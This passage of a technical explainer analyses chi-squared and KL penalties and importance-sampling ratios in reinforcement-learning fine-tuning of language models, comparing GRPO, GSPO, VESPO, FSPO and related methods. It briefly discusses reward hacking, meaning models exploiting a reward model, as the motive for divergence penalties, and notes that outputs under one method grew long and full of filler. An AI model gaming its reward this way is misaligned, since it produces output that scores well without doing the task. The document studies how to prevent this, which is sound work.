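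The approximation is accurate only when the total difference over the whole output is small, not just the difference at each token. For a typical 1,000-token output in the running example, the local excesses sum to 10, while W − 1 is about 149. For one of the rare outputs with a W of 2.8 million, they sum to about 20. The approximation therefore gives the rare output about twice the typical output's penalty, when it should give nearly 19,000 times as much.

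Leaving out the prefix ratio can also destabilise training directly. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) reused stored outputs for 1,024 updates with loose limits on the token ratios, and training collapsed. In low-scoring answers, the model had cut the probability of some tokens to less than a ten-thousandth of its original value. Removing those tokens from the update didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after them did. The later tokens had ordinary ratios, and it was clear only from their prefix ratios that the model would now almost never reach them. These prefix ratios were far below 1, whereas chi-squared is sensitive to ratios far above 1, but a penalty based only on each token's own ratio misses both.

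### The factor of two

Treating the charges as fixed rewards is exact for KL. For chi-squared, it gives half the gradient. Differentiating the definition directly,

$$\nabla \chi^2 \;=\; \nabla \sum_y \frac{P(y)^2}{Q(y)} \;=\; \sum_y \frac{2P(y)\,\nabla P(y)}{Q(y)} \;=\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_P[\,W\,\nabla\log P\,]$$

A fixed reward of W − 1 gives $\mathbb{E}_P[W\,\nabla\log P]$, without the factor of 2. The −1 makes no difference because ∇log P averages to zero under P. The missing half comes from W changing with P. Raising an output's probability under P increases both how often it is sampled and its ratio W, and these two effects contribute equally to the gradient.

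In the one-token case, for example, if P gives the favoured option probability a, chi-squared is (2a − 1)², and its slope at a = 0.55 is 0.4. Holding the rewards for the two options fixed at 0.1 and −0.1 gives a slope of 0.2. For KL, differentiating directly and holding the rewards fixed both give 0.201.

Using W as a loss and letting software differentiate it gives only the other half of the gradient. Adding the two halves gives the full gradient, as does doubling the fixed reward. If the outputs come from Q, differentiating the average of W² over them gives the full gradient, because Q doesn't change during training.

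The error amounts to using half the intended β, so someone who tunes β by trial and error will never notice it. It matters when β comes from a formula. At the best possible trade-off between reward and chi-squared, moving a little probability from one output to another gains nothing, so r − 2βW has the same value for every output. Since W averages 1 under Q,

$$W \;=\; 1 + \frac{r - \mathbb{E}_Q[r]}{2\beta}$$

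as long as this isn't negative for any output. Halving the gradient doubles W's distance from 1 and therefore makes chi-squared four times as large as intended. Doubling β can't repair a penalty that combines KL and chi-squared, like the one that Huang and colleagues use. In that case only the chi-squared part needs doubling. Their halved definition of chi-squared needs no correction, because its gradient is exactly $\mathbb{E}_P[W\,\nabla\log P]$.

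### What to charge instead

**Summed per-token chi-squared.** The simplest replacement adds up $c_t$ over the tokens of each output from P. Each $c_t$ is easy to compute exactly from the two next-token distributions, or to estimate from the sampled token as $w_t - 1$. The sum grows linearly with length. It is never smaller than the KL divergence of the whole output, because per-token KL never exceeds $c_t$, so keeping it small gives every guarantee that a small KL does. But it doesn't determine the chi-squared divergence of the output, as the earlier two-token example showed.

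Its gradient has a trap of its own. Yao, Wang and colleagues derive the gradient for any f-divergence summed over tokens in this way. They apply it only to KL, but putting chi-squared into their formula gives token t the weight

$$2(w_t - 1) + \sum_{s>t}(w_s - 1)$$

Token t's own penalty counts twice, because changing the token's probability affects both how often P incurs the penalty and how large it is. Later penalties count once, because token t affects only how often P reaches them. No single change to β corrects code that counts every penalty once.

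A variant of the penalty sums log(1 + $c_t$) instead of $c_t$. This gives a tighter upper bound on KL and is less sensitive to rare tokens. For example, a token with probability 0.1 under P and 0.001 under Q adds 2.4 to the penalty instead of 9.8.

One can apply the exact penalty as $W_{t-1}(w_t - 1)$ at each token or as $W - 1$ once at the end. Both give the right gradient after doubling. The per-token version should be less noisy because each token's weight leaves out the penalties from earlier tokens, but this hardly helps on long outputs. In the 1,000-token example, it cuts the mean square of the weight by 99% for the last token, by about half fifty tokens from the end, and by almost nothing more than 200 tokens from the end. The average reduction over all positions is about 7%. Nearly all of the noise comes from a few outputs with enormous ratios, however the penalty is spread over their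 tokens.

A single penalty at the end of the output also works badly with GRPO, because one output with a very large W can almost erase the reward signal for its whole group. Suppose one answer in a group of eight has a W of 2.8 million and β is 0.01. Its penalty is 28,000, which raises the group's standard deviation to about 9,300. After normalisation, a right and a wrong answer among the other seven differ by about 0.0001. Without the penalty, they would differ by 2 if half the group were right.

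**Order-2 Rényi divergence.** Penalising log(1 + χ²) solves the problem of scale. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\log(1+\chi^2) \;=\; \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_P[\,W\,\nabla\log P\,]}{\mathbb{E}_P[W]}$$

which is twice the average of ∇log P under the tilted distribution. In a batch, each output's weight is its W divided by the sum of all the W's, so no weight can exceed 1. But the gradient still depends on the same few outputs. In the 1,000-token example, one output in a batch of 64 typically carries around half the total weight. With only one output per prompt, its weight is always 1, and the average gradient is zero. The penalty then has no effect except to add noise. It also can't be a fixed charge on each output, because the logarithm applies to the average over outputs.

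If every token ratio is capped at r, then W is at most $r^T$, and so is 1 + χ². A cap of 1.2 still allows a chi-squared of about 10⁷⁹ over 1,000 tokens. Guaranteeing a chi-squared of at most 1 over that length would require a cap of about 1.0007. A cap does prevent the worst rare-token cases, where a single position makes chi-squared large.

Clipping is not such a cap, although people often describe it as one. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), on which GRPO builds, computes the ratio of each token's probability under P to its probability under the sampling model, usually a slightly older copy of P that generated the training outputs. Once a token's ratio has left a set interval, PPO ignores any update from that token that would push the ratio further out. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, point out that this doesn't strictly bound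 the ratio. All tokens share the same parameters, so updates from other tokens can still move it.

The table compares these options when every one of 1,000 tokens differs as in the running example.

| Penalty | Value | Growth with length | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, charging log $w_t$ | 5.0 | linear | responds weakly to large ratios |
| Summed per-token chi-squared | 10 | linear | ignores the prefix ratio |
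| Exact charges with the running ratio | 21,000 | exponential | depends on very rare outputs |
| W − 1, charged at the end | 21,000 | exponential | the same, with slightly more noise |
| Order-2 Rényi | 9.95 | linear | depends on the same rare outputs |
| Every token ratio capped at 1.1 | at most 2 × 10⁴¹ | exponential limit | guarantee too loose to use |

For long outputs, summed per-token chi-squared is probably the most practical of the chi-squared options, as long as nobody reports it as the chi-squared divergence of the whole output. The exact penalty is reasonable for outputs of up to about a hundred tokens when the differences between the models are this small.

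### The cost of a long answer

A fixed coefficient on the chi-squared divergence of the whole output penalizes long outputs heavily. The argument below is derived from the product rule, not from reported experiments.

If rewards range from 0 to 1, β is 0.01, and every token differs as in the running example, the chi-squared penalty is 0.017 for outputs of 100 tokens. It exceeds the largest possible reward at about 464 tokens and reaches 210 at 1,000 tokens, where each additional token adds about 2.1, more than twice the largest reward. A KL penalty with the same coefficient rises from 0.005 at 100 tokens to 0.05 at 1,000.

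Training can lower the penalty by reducing the difference at each token or by writing less. To see how strong the second incentive is, suppose that Q writes a 100-token answer half the time and a 1,000-token answer otherwise, and that P differs from Q by the same amount per token in both. Let a be the share of long answers that P writes. Then

$$1+\chi^2 \;=\; 2(1-a)^2\,(1.01)^{100} + 2a^2\,(1.01)^{1000}$$

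Under the chi-squared penalty, P would keep writing both lengths equally often only if the long answers earned 419 more reward than the short ones. With the same coefficient, the required difference is 0.045 under KL and 0.040 under the order-2 Rényi divergence. If the long answers are always right and the short ones always wrong, the difference in reward is only 1. The optimal P then writes the long, correct answer about once in 760 attempts under the chi-squared penalty, and nearly every time under the KL penalty.

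This calculation holds the difference at each token fixed. A perfect optimiser would remove any difference that earned no reward. The formula derived above for the ideal W doesn't contain the length, so two answers with the same reward would have the same ratio, whether they had 100 tokens or 1,000. The penalty therefore favours brevity only to the extent that training can't remove unrewarded differences. Real training probably never removes all of them, because every update comes from a noisy sample and changes the model's behaviour on many other prefixes.

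Averaging the per-token penalties over an output, instead of summing them, stops the total from growing with length, but a model could then lower its penalty by padding. Suppose the two models' next-token distributions differ substantially at 20 positions in a 1,000-token output and are identical at the rest. Adding 9,000 tokens at which the distributions are identical cuts the average penalty to a tenth but doesn't change the KL or chi-squared divergence of the output.

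### What published methods penalise

Several recent methods add a chi-squared term to token-level training. They usually compute the divergence per token, and they usually compare the trained model with the sampling model rather than the base model.

Simple Policy Optimization (SPO) replaces PPO's clipping with a penalty on $(w_t - 1)^2$, where $w_t$ is now the token's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the sampling model. Yao, Zhou and colleagues show that the average penalty is a per-token chi-squared divergence, with each token weighted by the absolute value of its advantage. They consider this penalty too sensitive to rare tokens. Their method, Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO), multiplies each term by the sampling model's probability of the token, which turns chi-squared into a sum of squared differences in probability.

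Two of the paper's examples show how much DRPO's measure differs from chi-squared. In one, a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, which contributes 0.098 to chi-squared but only 0.000001 to DRPO's measure. In the other, a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, which contributes 0.036 to both.

In six set-ups with mathematics problems, DRPO matched or beat the best alternative, while SPO and GRPO were generally unstable and often collapsed at low numerical precision. Removing the advantage weights from SPO, which leaves plain per-token chi-squared, made training worse. These results are a good reason to avoid unbounded per-token weights when the aim is stable updates. They are weaker evidence about reward hacking, because a program checked the answers and there was no reward model to exploit. A penalty that gives rare tokens almost no weight also does little to limit the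 chi-squared divergence of the whole output.

*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* (Luo, Han et al., 2026) reports better results with a similar penalty. Its method, R²VPO, limits the average of $(w_t - 1)^2$ over the sampling model's tokens and adjusts the penalty's coefficient during training to meet the limit. The paper reports an average relative gain of 35% in mathematical reasoning, and better scores than GRPO and other strong baselines in six of seven settings. The adjustable coefficient may explain some of the difference from the SPO results.

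The name "ratio variance" can be confusing, because the variance of W under Q is the chi-squared divergence of the whole output. R²VPO restricts the variance of single-token ratios, which is the per-token chi-squared divergence averaged over the sampling model's prefixes. Those prefixes don't change as P changes, so a token's gradient doesn't need to include penalties at later tokens. The penalty therefore subtracts $2\lambda(w_t - 1)$ from each token's advantage, where λ is the penalty coefficient.

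As the sampling model's probability for a token approaches zero, the exact value of this variance grows much faster than KL. If P gives a token probability 0.01 and the sampling model's probability falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, the token's contribution to chi-squared rises from about 1 to 100, while its contribution to KL rises from 0.046 to 0.092. An earlier version of the paper, *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), claims the reverse, that the variance stays stable whereas KL can explode. The variance may look stable in training data because the sampling model rarely writes such a token.

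*Read the Trace, Steer the Path* (2026) trains diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in many positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Its penalty applies only to token ratios above 1, squaring the excess over 1 and averaging over a set of tokens. The paper cites Huang and colleagues as motivation, but their penalty concerns the ratio of the whole output, whereas this one softly limits sudden jumps at single tokens.

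Laidlaw and colleagues come closer to the exact rule. They distinguish two penalties. One is on action distributions and compares the models' action probabilities at each state. The other is on occupancy measures and compares how often the models reach each state and take each action there. For a language model, a state is a prefix, and there is only one way to reach it. The occupancy ratio at a position is therefore the running ratio $W_t$, ignoring discounting, and the occupancy chi-squared is a weighted average of the chi-squared divergences of the prefixes. With equal weights, it is about 2,100 in the 1,000-token example, a tenth of the value for the whole output. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the occupancy chi-squared with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the two models' behaviour apart. A discriminator isn't necessary for two language models, because their probabilities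 are directly available, and it wouldn't help with outputs that never appear in the sample.

| Method | What it penalises | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| SPO | per-token chi-squared, weighted by advantage | sampling model |
| DRPO | squared probability differences, weighted by advantage | sampling model |
| R²VPO | average per-token chi-squared | sampling model |
| *Read the Trace, Steer the Path* | squared excess of token ratios above 1 | previous version of the model |
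| *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* | KL of the whole output | reference model |
| Occupancy-measure penalty | average chi-squared of the prefixes | base model |

Papers could prevent much of this confusion by using separate symbols. For KL and total variation, *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one symbol for the divergence at a single prefix, another for the largest such value, and a third for the divergence over the whole sequence.

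A penalty against the sampling model limits how far P moves before the next batch of samples, but the comparison then starts again from the new model, so small changes can accumulate. If each of 100 rounds multiplies a token's probability by 1.01, the token ends up 2.7 times as likely as it was under the base model. The guarantee against reward hacking is relative to the base model, so drift from the base model needs a separate penalty or at least separate monitoring.

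## Reusing samples from an older or slightly different model

The growth of chi-squared with output length also affects developers who never chose it as a penalty. Training usually uses outputs from a slightly older copy of the model being updated, running on different software. Correcting for this exactly means weighting each output by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the copy that generated it, and the variance of that ratio is a chi-squared divergence.

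In this section, S is the sampling model, which wrote the outputs, and the ratios $w_t$ and W compare P with S instead of with the base model. The gradient of the average reward r under P is then

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_P[r] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_S\big[\,W\,r\,\nabla\log P\,\big]$$

This is importance sampling, and it gives the right gradient on average. But the variance of the weights, χ²(P‖S), compounds with output length. If P and S differ at every token as in the running example, 21,000 outputs of 1,000 tokens each give an effective sample size of about one.

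### Why the samples don't match the model

One reason the samples don't match the current model is staleness, meaning that the model has been updated since it generated them. Long outputs take minutes to generate, and the hardware is efficient only when generating many at once, so developers generate a large batch, split it into mini-batches and update the model after each one. By the eighth mini-batch, the model has changed seven times. In asynchronous training, generation continues during the updates, so a single output can contain tokens from several versions of the model.

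The other reason is that one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates the outputs, and another, such as Megatron or FSDP, computes the gradients. Both load the same parameters, but they give the same token different probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in low-level code, the order of additions and numerical precision. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A rounding difference can send a token to different experts, which changes the probabilities much more than the rounding alone would.

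Zheng and colleagues separate the two effects by splitting the token ratio:

$$w_t \;=\; \frac{p_t}{s_t} \;=\; \frac{p_t^{\text{old}}}{s_t} \times \frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{old}}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the inference software's probability for the token under the old parameters, $p_t^{\text{old}}$ is the training software's probability under those same parameters, and $p_t$ is the current model's probability. The first factor measures the software mismatch and the second measures staleness. The original GRPO objective contains only the second.

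The effect of the software mismatch depends on its size and the length of the output. If P and S differ by 0.3% at every token, with ratios of 1.003 and 0.997 equally likely under S, chi-squared is only about 0.4 after 37,100 tokens. If they differ by 3%, it is about 3 × 10¹⁴. *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* (2026) describes attempts to remove the mismatch by making inference reproduce the training software's results bit for bit or by using higher precision, but neither method addresses staleness.

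### Measurements of the ratio

In *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured log W for 217,454 outputs over a full training run. Its standard deviation grew roughly as 0.0304√L, where L is the output length in tokens, reaching 0.96 at 1,000 tokens and 3.0 at 10,000. A shift of one standard deviation from the mean of log W therefore multiplies or divides the ratio W by 2.6 at 1,000 tokens and by 21 at 10,000.

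This is the most direct evidence here that chi-squared divergence multiplies with output length, because the logarithm of a product of many weakly dependent ratios should spread out in this way. The evidence doesn't depend on which training method works best.

The chi-squared value calculated from this measurement is less certain. If log W follows a bell curve with variance v under S, its mean must be −v/2 for W to average 1, and 1 + χ² is then exp(v). With the measured spread, chi-squared would be about 1.5 at 1,000 tokens and 10,000 at 10,000 tokens. But the mean of log W at 10,000 tokens should then be about −4.6, and Mao and colleagues found it small enough to treat as zero. With a mean of zero and the same spread, W would average about 100 instead of 1. The inference software may have generated the outputs while the training software computed the ratio's denominator, in which case the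 outputs didn't come from the model in the denominator. The measured tails were also slightly heavier than a bell curve's, and chi-squared depends heavily on the tails.

Piché and colleagues measured effective sample size while training a 7-billion-parameter model on 17,000 mathematics problems. They compared PipelineRL, which sends new parameters to the generating machines partway through an output, with ordinary training that makes 8, 16 or 32 updates per generated batch. PipelineRL's oldest tokens were more out of date than those in any of the three ordinary runs, and some lagged by more than 50,000 samples, or about 49 updates. Its effective sample size was still similar to that of the run with 8 updates per batch. With 16 updates, and especially with 32, the effective sample size fell during training, and a run with 64 updates diverged.

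The product rule may explain why such old tokens did so little harm. In PipelineRL, only the tokens at the start of an output are very old. If the model drifts steadily, log $w_t$ is proportional to a token's age, and the per-token chi-squared is proportional to the age squared. If the tokens in an output range evenly from 32 updates old to current, its log(1 + χ²) is then a third of what it would be if every token were 32 updates old.

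The effective sample sizes show compounding only if Piché and colleagues computed them from sequence ratios. If they used token ratios, the sample sizes show only the per-token divergence. The paper calls the ratios "importance weights", and its notation doesn't make clear which kind they are.

### Replacing the sequence ratio with token ratios

The most common remedy, which GRPO takes from PPO, weights each token's term in the gradient by that token's own ratio:

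$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\sum_t w_t\,A\,\nabla\log p_t\Big]$$

A is the output's advantage. The mean square of the weight is now $1 + c_t$, or 1.01 in the running example, whatever the length. The bias comes from the ratios that this leaves out. The exact weight for token t is

$$W \;=\; W_{t-1} \times w_t \times \frac{W}{W_t}$$

The factor $W_{t-1}$ corrects for how often P would reach the prefix. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* notes that a token-level correction does not change the distribution of prefixes. The last factor corrects for how P would continue after token t. In *COPC*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the error from omitting this factor "advantage staleness", because the advantage still reflects how the old model would have finished the answer.

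An example adapted from Mao and colleagues shows the effect. Two answers share an opening that P and S are equally likely to write. S then finishes correctly half the time, and P does so 80% of the time. Let the advantage be 0.5 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. The sequence ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, so the opening's average weighted advantage is

$$0.5 \times 1.6 \times 0.5 \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \;=\; 0.3$$

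and the update makes the opening more likely. With token ratios, the opening has a weight of 1 in both answers, and its two contributions cancel. The update ignores the fact that P now usually finishes this opening correctly.

Zheng and colleagues justify token ratios with the first-order approximation from the previous section, which replaces W with 1 plus the sum of the excesses $\delta_t = w_t - 1$. Multiplying this by the reward and differentiating gives the token-level gradient. Differentiating loses an order of accuracy, because a dropped product $\delta_s\delta_t$ is second-order small but its gradient, $\delta_s\nabla\delta_t + \delta_t\nabla\delta_s$, is only first-order small. For each token t, there are T − 1 missing terms of the form $\delta_s\nabla\delta_t$. Shen and colleagues show that, to first order, the token-level weight omits the sum of $w_s - 1$ over all the other tokens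 in the output.

The approximation therefore fails on long outputs. With the spread that Mao and colleagues measured, the omitted factor is typically about 2.6 or 1/2.6 for a 1,000-token output, and about 21 or 1/21 for a 10,000-token output.

Some papers treat the approximation as exact. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces W with the sum of the token ratios and then proves a theorem "assuming token-level IS is unbiased" (IS is importance sampling). That assumption fails when every reward is 1, because the average reward is 1 but the sum of the ratios averages T. Dividing by the length fixes this case but not the example with the shared opening. The experiments may still be sound, but the theorem doesn't explain their results.

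GRPO's clipping also leaves some large weights in place. It removes a token with a negative advantage only when the token's ratio is too low, so the token keeps its full weight no matter how large the ratio becomes.

### Taking the geometric mean

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) gives every token in an output the same weight, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$W^{1/T} \;=\; \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log w_t\Big)$$

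The variance nearly disappears, but so does most of the correction. In the 1,000-token example, a typical output from P has a W of about 150 and gets a weight of 1.005, while a rare output with a W of 2.8 million gets 1.015. Shen and colleagues show that the weights correspond to sampling from a distribution proportional to $S^{1-1/T}P^{1/T}$. As outputs get longer, this distribution approaches S, so the update follows the old model's distribution almost exactly.

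The bias also depends on length. A 100-token output with W = 2.7 and a 1,000-token output with W = 22,000 have the same geometric mean, 1.01, so they get the same weight.

### Truncating and masking

Capping the ratio at c replaces W with min(W, c). The mean square of the capped weight is then at most c at any output length, because min(W, c)² is at most cW and W averages 1. PipelineRL caps its weights this way, with c = 5.

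Capping the weights makes the update undercount the outputs that P favours most. In the 1,000-token example, about 85% of P's own outputs have a W above 5. The capped weights average about 0.23 instead of 1, and the missing 0.77 comes entirely from those outputs. Capping each token's ratio instead causes much less distortion at any one token, but the update is still biased because each token's weight ignores the rest of the output.

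Hu and colleagues use masking, with a rule from an earlier method, SAO, that keeps $w_t$ as the weight if it lies between $1-\varepsilon_\ell$ and $1+\varepsilon_h$ and otherwise sets the weight to zero. This bounds the weight on both sides, whatever the sign of the advantage. It also removes the tokens on which the two models disagree most, so they contribute nothing to the update. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) has a softer rule, which uses rejection sampling to decide whether a token gets a weight of 1 or keeps its ratio.

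### Limits that depend on length

Any fixed limit on a sequence-level weight treats short and long outputs differently, because the spread of log W grows with length. Mao and colleagues compare three limits. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) limits W itself. GSPO limits the geometric mean, so its limit on log W grows in proportion to length. Their method, Fair Sequence Policy Optimization (FSPO), limits log W to ±c√L, which grows at the same rate as the spread.

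The table gives the share of outputs beyond each limit, assuming log W follows a normal distribution with mean zero and the measured spread. The upper limits are 1.667 for W in RLOO, 1.0004 for the geometric mean in GSPO (from the experiments of Shen and colleagues) and c = 0.03 for FSPO. The calculation applies them symmetrically to log W.

| Output length | Beyond RLOO's limit | Beyond GSPO's limit | Beyond FSPO's limit |
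|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 90% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 68% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 87% | 19% | 32% |

RLOO mostly clips long outputs, while GSPO mostly clips short ones. Actual clipping rates are lower because clipping applies in only one direction for each sign of the advantage, but Mao and colleagues saw the same pattern in training. They also measured how unevenly each method accepts outputs of different lengths, where zero is perfectly even, and found 0.162 for RLOO, 0.264 for GSPO and 0.037 for FSPO.

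FSPO uses the full sequence ratio W when it falls within the clipping limits, so the remaining bias comes from the clipped outputs. For an output of L tokens, the cap on W is exp(0.03√L), which is 2.6 at 1,000 tokens and 20 at 10,000. The variance can therefore still grow with length, but more slowly than exponentially.

### VESPO's smooth weight

VESPO also keeps the sequence ratio but passes it through a smooth function that rises and then falls. Shen and colleagues look for a distribution over outputs that stays close to S, favours outputs with a high log W and keeps the average of W below a limit C. The solution is proportional to S times $W^a e^{-bW}$. With a = 1 and b = 0, it would be P itself. In practice they rescale the weight so that it equals 1 when W = 1:

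$$\varphi(W) \;=\; W^{a}\,e^{\,b(1-W)}$$

They use a = 2 and b = 3 when an output's advantage is positive, and a = 3 and b = 2 when it is negative.

Their variance bound takes two steps. Let K be the largest value of φ(W)/W, which is finite only if a is at least 1. Then φ² is at most K·W·φ. The average of Wφ under S is Z times the average of W under the new distribution, where Z is the average of φ under S. If that average of W is at most C,

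$$\mathbb{E}_S[\varphi(W)^2] \;\le\; Z\,K\,C$$

K is 2.46 for the first pair of settings and 1 for the second. The bound depends on the limit C, which the training code doesn't enforce, because a and b are tuned settings. A simpler bound doesn't need that limit. φ never exceeds 1.21 for the first pair or 1.24 for the second, so its mean square is at most about 1.5 for any two models and any length.

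A bounded mean square doesn't by itself make the estimate good, since shrinking all the weights towards zero would also bound it. Useful outputs also need to get enough weight. VESPO avoids the explosion by giving almost no weight to the outputs that cause it. In the 1,000-token example, a typical output from S has a W of 0.007 and gets a weight of about 0.001, while a typical output from P has a W of 150 and gets a weight of about 10⁻¹⁹⁰. Only outputs with a W between about 0.08 and 2.3 get a weight above 0.1, and they make up 18% of S's outputs and 9% of P's.

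The next table compares the remedies in this example. The middle column gives the effective sample size as a share of the batch.

| Weight | Effective share of the batch | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.005% | none |
| $w_t$ | 99% | ignores every other token's ratio |
| $W^{1/T}$ | almost 100% | hardly corrects long outputs |
| min(W, 5) | 8% | undercounts outputs that P favours |
| $W^2 e^{3(1-W)}$ | 14% | drops outputs with W far from 1 |

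A high share only means that the estimate is steady. Giving every output a weight of 1 would score 100% and correct nothing.

### Which remedy trains better

Zheng and colleagues tested token ratios on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, using 4,096 mathematics problems and outputs of up to 32,768 tokens. They generated the outputs in 8-bit precision and trained in 16-bit to make the software mismatch large. When the samples came from the current model, the token ratio corrected only for this mismatch, and training with the ratio was the most stable. Removing the ratio made training collapse quickly. Dividing each output's contribution by its length kept training stable but lowered the scores.

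They then made 2, 4 or 8 updates per batch. Stable training now required both clipping and routing replay, which records the experts that processed each token and uses the same ones during the update. Replaying the training software's choice of experts worked best with 2 updates, while replaying the inference software's choice worked best with 4 or 8.

These results show that small per-token differences can ruin training, but not that the product of the ratios is responsible, since no run used the whole product and all had the same maximum length. Routing replay also reduced the software mismatch without improving scores when there was no staleness. Zheng and colleagues think replay changes the model being trained, which may cancel the benefit.

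Shen and colleagues varied staleness more widely, splitting each generated batch into 4 to 64 mini-batches. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, also a mixture-of-experts model, for 1,500 updates with outputs of up to 16,384 tokens. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics tests. SAPO applies a smooth weight to token ratios.

| Mini-batches per batch | GRPO | GSPO | SAPO | VESPO |
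|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0 | 59.9 | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| 8 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 51.7 | 70.0 |
| 16 | 51.1 | 58.3 | 50.5 | 67.3 |
| 32 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 20.9 | 64.5 |
| 64 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 16.5 | 61.8 |

VESPO is ahead in every row, but its lead over GRPO shrinks from 16 points with 4 mini-batches to 13 with 64. If the lead came from handling compounded ratios better, it should grow with staleness. The lead over GSPO does grow, from 10 points to 14, and SAPO collapses, so staleness hurts some methods more than others. The table is good evidence that VESPO trains this model better, but weak evidence that its handling of compounded ratios is the reason.

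These comparisons come from the VESPO paper itself, which chose each method's best checkpoint by its average accuracy on the evaluation tests. The table has one number per setting and no measure of variation between runs. VESPO's advantage was also smaller in other settings. With 8 mini-batches, it tied with SAPO at 60.9 on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and led GRPO by 28.3 to 26.8 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On code, it scored 63.0 against SAPO's 61.8.

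One of their ablations comes closer to testing the role of the whole product. When they replaced W with its geometric mean inside VESPO's function, training collapsed around step 350, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the length bias. But the geometric mean is so close to 1 that the function gives nearly every output a weight of about 1, so this version had almost no protection against stale outputs. That alone might explain the collapse. A cleaner test would keep the per-token mismatch fixed and vary only the output length.

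Mao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models for 144 steps with a single random seed. On the 8-billion-parameter model, FSPO's best checkpoint averaged 49.8% on three mathematics tests, against 47.8% for RLOO, 47.7% for GRPO and 47.0% for GSPO. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, RLOO's best checkpoint was slightly better than FSPO's, at 29.4% against 29.2%. Raising RLOO's fixed upper limit to 20 didn't help, which suggests that FSPO's gain doesn't come simply from being more lenient towards long outputs. Under RLOO, outputs eventually became extremely long and full of filler. Mao and colleagues suggest that clipping removed the negative signal from long wrong answers, as a fixed limit on a growing ratio would.

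On Qwen3-8B-Base, GSPO beat GRPO by 1.8 points in Shen and colleagues' experiments but lost to it by 0.7 points in Mao and colleagues'. The training settings differed, so neither result refutes the other, but a difference of a point or two is not a reliable basis for ranking the methods.

Token ratios can also work on very stale outputs when combined with other corrections. Hu and colleagues combine token masking with a separate model that predicts the reward from each prefix. They use clipped token ratios to adjust that model's estimates for how P would continue, which addresses the continuation factor that GRPO leaves out. Their method beat the strongest asynchronous alternative by 2.0 points in mathematics with tools and by 2.8 in search, and its gains persisted when the outputs were 64 updates old. So training on very stale outputs can work without the full sequence ratio, although an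 exact correction requires it.
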